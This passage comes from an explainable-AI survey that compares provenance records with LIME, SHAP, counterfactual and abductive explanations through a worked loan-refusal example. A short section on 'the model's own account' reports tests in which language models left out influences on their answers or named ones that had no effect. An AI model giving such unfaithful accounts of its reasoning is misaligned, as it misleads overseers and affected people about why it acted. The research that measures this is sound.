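A second gap is that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes. Some check whether sources support an answer, others block dangerous tool calls, and others help developers find errors. The evidence for this gap is limited because the survey's comparison lists only each system's main purpose. The researchers also found systems by starting from 15 chosen works and following citations, so they may have missed some that do more.

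The third gap is in testing. None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue of benchmarks covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final action and its repair. Some measures, such as the share of a run's real dependencies that a system records, still lack an agreed definition. Researchers could find the real dependencies by changing one input at a time and replaying the step, but this takes at least one replay for each possible link.

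People may also disagree about the correct graph. In Ana's run, one annotator might say that the second bureau query depended on the first bureau's answer, and another that the agent would have queried both anyway. The survey suggests accepting any graph that fits stated conventions, scoring each link by how many annotators marked it, or keeping a minimal set of links that explains the result on replay. For the flag on Ana's name, the last option would keep one of the three combinations, such as c1 with m1, and drop the other two, although each is enough on its own.

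## Recorded provenance compared with post hoc explanation

Even a complete log of Ana's refusal does not show how much her debt of 13 lowered the score. Post hoc explanations are meant to show this, mostly by running the model on altered inputs. A language model can also write an account of its own answer.

### LIME: a simple formula near one applicant

LIME approximates the model with a simpler one that only has to be accurate for data close to one applicant's. The software makes many altered copies of Ana's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, to the results, giving more weight to the copies most similar to her original data.

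For Ana, LIME's result would be much like the straight line that PrIU substitutes for the model's curve. LIME would estimate that p rises by about 0.005 for each extra thousand of income, and falls by about 0.025 for each extra thousand of debt and 0.075 for each missed payment. Like PrIU's line, these estimates are accurate for small changes and less accurate for large ones.

Nothing guarantees how far from Ana the formula stays accurate. The result also depends on the number of copies and how quickly their weight falls with distance, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. If the lender used a single decision tree, LIME with a narrow setting could find no effects, because a tree's output stays the same until an input crosses one of its thresholds.

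### SHAP: dividing up a difference

SHAP uses Shapley values to measure how much each input contributes to a model's output, just as Datascope uses them to value training records. It compares Ana with a baseline, which can be one other applicant or the average over many. The formula is the same, but model quality is replaced by v(S), the model's expected output when the inputs in a set S have Ana's values and the others come from the baseline. The software starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to Ana's values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. These averages, called attributions, add up to the difference between the model's output for Ana and its output for the baseline.

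For Ana's z, the order doesn't matter because z is a sum. Each attribution is the input's weight times the input's difference from its baseline, so a baseline debt of 5 gives −0.1 · (13 − 5) = −0.8.

| Baseline | z of the baseline | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 5, no missed payments | 1.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Income 30, debt 3, 2 missed payments | 1.3 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

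The main reason for Ana's low score is her missed payments in the first row and her debt in the second, and both rows are correct. If the lender explained p instead of z, the explanation would also depend on the order in which the software switches the inputs. With the first baseline, the debt lowers p by 0.12 if the software switches it first and by 0.19 if it switches it last. The average over all orders is 0.16.

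The same reversal can happen with realistic credit models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available credit. The delinquency was the main reason for her lower score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, but her use of credit was the main reason when she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rules on credit decisions, describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. A lender can therefore change the main reason it reports without breaking any rule on methods.

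Neither row of Ana's table shows that m2 duplicates m1 or that c2 is not her account. SHAP uses only the 13 and the 3 that went into the model. Provenance shows that m1 and m2 came from two bureaus and that the lender's matching step put c2 in her file. An investigator can check both. But the provenance does not include the −0.8 or the −1.0, because it does not measure how much weight an input had.

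### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have led to a different result. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives different values for some inputs and the score the model would have returned if everything else had stayed the same.

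Several changes would have lifted Ana over the threshold:

- an income of 51 instead of 30
- a debt of 8.9 instead of 13
- one missed payment instead of three
- a debt of 11 and two missed payments

The smallest change that would have altered a decision depends on how one compares a missed payment with 1,000 in debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals that are realistic for them, with the aim of helping them understand the decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

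A replay can confirm that each statement is true of the model, without any knowledge of what causes people to repay. The weakness for Ana is the assumption that everything else stays the same. With a debt of 4 and still three missed payments, she would score 0.71. But removing the namesake's account also removes a missed payment, so the correct score is 0.77, which the lender can find only by starting from the records.

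The number of possible counterfactuals also grows quickly. In a standard dataset of German credit applications with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

### Abductive explanations: what settles the outcome

Abductive explanations, the minimal sets of inputs that fix an outcome, come with a formal guarantee. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, state the condition for a set X of inputs as

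for all x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in X, then f(x′) has the same outcome.

Ω is the range of inputs that the guarantee covers. For Ana, it might include incomes from 20 to 40, debts from 10 to 16, and two to four missed payments. The usual method starts with all the inputs and tries to free them one at a time, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes. The score stays below 0.6 as long as z is below 0.405:

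| Inputs free to vary | Highest possible z | Always below 0.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | Yes | Income is not needed |
| Income and debt | 0.5 | No | Debt stays |
| Income and missed payments | 0.5 | No | Missed payments stay |

The explanation is that a debt of 13 and three missed payments were enough, whatever Ana earned within that range. Testing debt first would have given a different explanation, income and missed payments. Any one of the three inputs can vary alone without changing the outcome, but letting any two vary together can change it. Software therefore cannot test each input separately and then drop every one that passes.

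The explanation also depends on the range of values each input can take. If incomes could go up to 100 and debts and missed payments down to zero, changing any one of the three inputs could change the decision, so the explanation would list all of Ana's data.

For neural networks, checking every input in a range is computationally hard, and the order in which the software tries the inputs strongly affects the running time and the size of the explanation. Choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is meant to find. FAME avoids choosing an order by calculating upper and lower limits on the network's output, which lets it free many inputs at once. The limits are conservative, so the guarantee holds, but the explanation may contain more inputs than necessary. Boumazouza and colleagues produced such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image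 network, for which exact methods are too slow.

The guarantee covers only the outcome. If Ana's debt and missed payments stay the same, her score could still be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, depending on her income.

### The model's own account

A language model can write a reason along with its answer. If the lender's agent writes "refused because of three missed payments", it generated that sentence the same way it generates any other text. No theorem links the sentence to the calculation that led to the refusal.

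In the tests reported in *Did the Model Use That?*, recent models often did not mention a suggestion that had influenced their answer, and one sometimes named a suggestion that had made no difference. A model's stated reasons therefore don't prove what influenced its answer, and the omission of a suggestion is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

Stated reasons are still useful because an investigator can check them against the log. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes part of the input for the answer. An investigator can edit a step, such as the sum of the two balances, and replay the rest to see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the written step affected the answer, but not whether the model left out something else.

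### The same attribution for opposite models

SHAP has stronger mathematical foundations than LIME, but those foundations do not support some common uses of its results. For example, people often take a negative attribution for debt to mean that less debt would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows why this inference can be wrong.

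Suppose two models use only the applicant's debt. In the first, z falls by 0.1 for each thousand of debt. In the second, z falls by 0.2 for each thousand up to 11 thousand, then rises by 0.2 for each thousand above that. Between the baseline debt of 5 thousand and Ana's 13 thousand, z falls by 0.8 in both models, so SHAP attributes −0.8 to debt in each. But if Ana paid off one thousand, the first model would raise her z by 0.1 and the second would lower it by 0.2.

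The theorem covers every method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. Consider any test that uses such attributions to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an applicant. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, then

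specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where these are the test's worst-case shares of correct answers for the two behaviours. Random guessing does equally well.

The researchers also tested this on real data, training ten neural networks per dataset and using attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables, LIME and two other local methods sometimes did better, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

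SHAP's −0.8 is still the correct share of a difference, and the mistake is treating it as advice. Ana's formula is linear, and the theorem doesn't cover linear models, so the sign of each weight does show which way to change that input. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on the changes of interest. The lender could replay Ana's case with debts from 8 to 18 and give her the scores.

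### High scores for irrelevant inputs

Another group of critics looks at how SHAP treats irrelevant inputs, which belong to no abductive explanation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives a small example in which the two approaches disagree completely. A model has two inputs that can be 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
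| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row. Whenever the first input is 1, the output is 1, so only the first input is relevant. SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25.

Fixing the first input at 1 raises the average output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. If the second input is already fixed, the average is 1.25 and fixing the first lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects cancel out. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

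One defence of SHAP is that it and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that researchers had justified the use of Shapley values by promising that an input without influence gets 0. Both points have some merit. The second input does affect the output for people whose first input is 0, and SHAP includes them in its average, which may suit a lender that wants to describe its model's behaviour across many applicants. But someone who asks what mattered in a single case could reasonably, but wrongly, take the 0.25 to mean that changing the second input would have had an effect.

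The critics also propose a corrected score. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected output with a value that is 1 if a set of inputs is enough to determine the outcome and 0 if it is not. An irrelevant input then always gets 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring agreement from 0 to 1 (identical) and giving most of the weight to the top three inputs. Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of flowers. The paper's conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is fair for most of the datasets but not all.

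The corrected score also loses information. In the narrow range used for Ana's abductive explanation, any two of her three inputs are enough to determine the outcome. The corrected score therefore gives each input 1/3, including income, which explains little of her low score under either SHAP baseline.

### When explanations disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they came across contradictory post hoc explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to the accompanying online study, participants either picked an explanation by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

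*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by pointing out that most reported disagreements compare different quantities. It recommends first checking whether two methods explain the same output against the same baseline. Ana's two SHAP results fail this check, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher who can see the settings can make this check, but an applicant who receives one sentence with one main reason cannot tell what the lender compared her with.

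Tests of explanations can disagree as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined several tests of whether an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. One test, sufficiency, checks whether the selected inputs alone lead to the same output. Another, comprehensiveness, checks whether the output changes without them. The flag on Ana's name shows how these tests can conflict:

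| Selected records | Flag with only these records | Flag without these records | Better under |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 and m1 | Yes | Yes | Sufficiency |
| c1 and c2 | No | No | Comprehensiveness |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that people have to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. They apply this to one bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons given in the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. The setting justified some of the procedure's choices but not others.

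Post hoc explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. Their proof, which they checked with the software Lean, is that two equally good models may rank a correlated pair in opposite orders, so any ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. In their credit example, income is the top factor in about half of 20 retrained models, and the ratio of debt to income is the top factor in the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

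They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. This is sensible for a lender that wants to know which factors matter in its market. But for Ana, the average would include at least 24 models that never scored her, and the EU Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". The lender would need to identify version 7 in its records and explain that model, even if version 8 would rank her inputs differently.

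### An explanation from the other side

Bordt and colleagues see a deeper problem in disputes like Ana's, because the lender computes the explanation and has an interest in making it hard to contest. It can choose the method, settings, model and baseline data without making a false statement. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations for a person could be quite different even when their predictions matched.

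The lender could use the baseline with no missed payments and tell Ana that her missed payments were the main reason. She knows that she once paid late, so she might accept that explanation. The other baseline would point to her debt, and a debt of 13 would surprise her because she owes 4.

Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods help when everyone has the same goal, such as when developers look for faults in their own model. In a dispute, they advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. The examiner would need version 7 and the exact inputs, and only the lender's records can supply both. A replay on those inputs would still return 0.50, so the examiner would also have to check the inputs.

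### Accurate records of a bad process

Provenance records a bad process as faithfully as a good one. The lender could keep a perfect record of a careless account match, a duplicate report and an unreasonable threshold, then present the file as evidence of a proper procedure. The file would show only that the procedure ran as recorded.

An investigator most needs an accurate record when the process was bad. The error with c2 is easy to find because the graph shows the matching step as it ran. An explanation that made the process look more sensible would hide the error. But someone still has to check the record against outside information, such as who really owns the account or what credit law requires. If the lender's software never stored the owner or the name of the bureau, the record may not show the mistake.

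Post hoc explanations have the same limit. SHAP explains the score of 0.50 correctly even though a stranger's debt went into it.

Conditional weight of evidence, the subject of Sudjianto and Burakov's paper, is a different measure that can help show what a model should have learned from an input. It measures how much a piece of information changes the odds of default once the rest of the file is known. If the information raises the probability of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is the logarithm of that, 0.81. If two indicators always record the same late payment, each has a value of 0, because the other already contains the information. Ana's model nevertheless subtracts 0.3 for each report. A gap like this would be a reason to look for duplicates, but the lender would need to have stored the two bureaus' reports as separate inputs, because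 Ana's model receives only their total.

### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What it explains | Guarantee | Conditions | Typical failure | What the lender must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance polynomial | How records produced a query result | Evaluating it gives the same result as rerunning the query | Positive queries, and some extensions | Stops at an opaque step | Records, query, polynomial |
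| Workflow provenance | Which steps ran, and on what | None beyond the accuracy of the log | Complete logging | Lists inputs that had no effect | Inputs, outputs and versions for every step |
| LIME | The model near one case | None | A suitable neighbourhood | Breaks down for larger changes | Model, inputs, settings, random seed |
| SHAP | The difference from a baseline | Attributions add up to the difference | A stated baseline and output scale | Main reason changes with the baseline | Model, inputs, baseline data |
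| Counterfactual | A change that alters the outcome | The model's outcome does change | All other inputs stay the same | One of many, perhaps unrealistic | Model, inputs, rule |
| Abductive explanation | Inputs that settle the outcome | No change to the others alters it | A stated range, and a model that software can check | Lists nearly every input | Model, inputs, range |
| Stated reasoning | The model's answer, in its own words | None | – | Omits what affected the answer | Full input and reply, model version |

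All the post hoc methods require a record of the inputs, and most also require the model. Without provenance, nobody can tell whether an explanation applies to Ana's score or to one from a later version of the model.

### Attribution inside the recorded chain

The two approaches complement each other if attribution covers only the opaque step and provenance covers the rest. The lender can measure how much each record contributed, rather than how much the debt did. It removes records in every possible combination, recalculates the totals with the recorded queries, runs version 7 on the results, and applies the Shapley formula to the scores. Five records have 32 possible selections, so this takes 32 runs.

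For Ana, the starting point is her application without any accounts or reports, which has z = 2.2. Where an account and a report have an effect only together, the formula splits it equally between them:

| Record | Attribution to z |
|---|---|
| c2 | −1.05 |
| c1 | −0.70 |
| m1, m2 and m3, each | −0.15 |

The total is −2.2, which brings z to 0, Ana's value. The largest attribution now belongs to her namesake's account, so an investigator would look there first. The investigator could then follow the provenance from c2 to the name of its owner and to the step that matched it to Ana. The calculation treats the model as opaque, so it would also work for a large neural network.

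It still involves choosing a baseline. Applicants without any accounts may be rare, and a complex model may behave strangely for people unlike those in its training data. With hundreds of records, the lender would also have to sample the selections instead of trying them all.

If the lender stores the explanation in the graph, as Huynh and colleagues suggest, it should also store the model version, the baseline and the settings. Fixing the baseline before anyone applies prevents the lender from picking a convenient one after a complaint.

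Anyone with access to a model's weights can also look inside the opaque step. FAME does this when it calculates limits on the output from the weights. For language models, researchers have developed ways to trace a single answer through the network. They replace parts of the model with more interpretable units, graph which units affected which, and test the graph by changing the matching signals in the original model. If a language model had read Ana's file, such a graph might show whether the staff remark about unanswered letters contributed to the refusal. But the graph describes an approximation of the model, and a lender that rents its model over the internet cannot make one. Even a perfect graph would start from the text the model received, which already listed c2 as Ana's.
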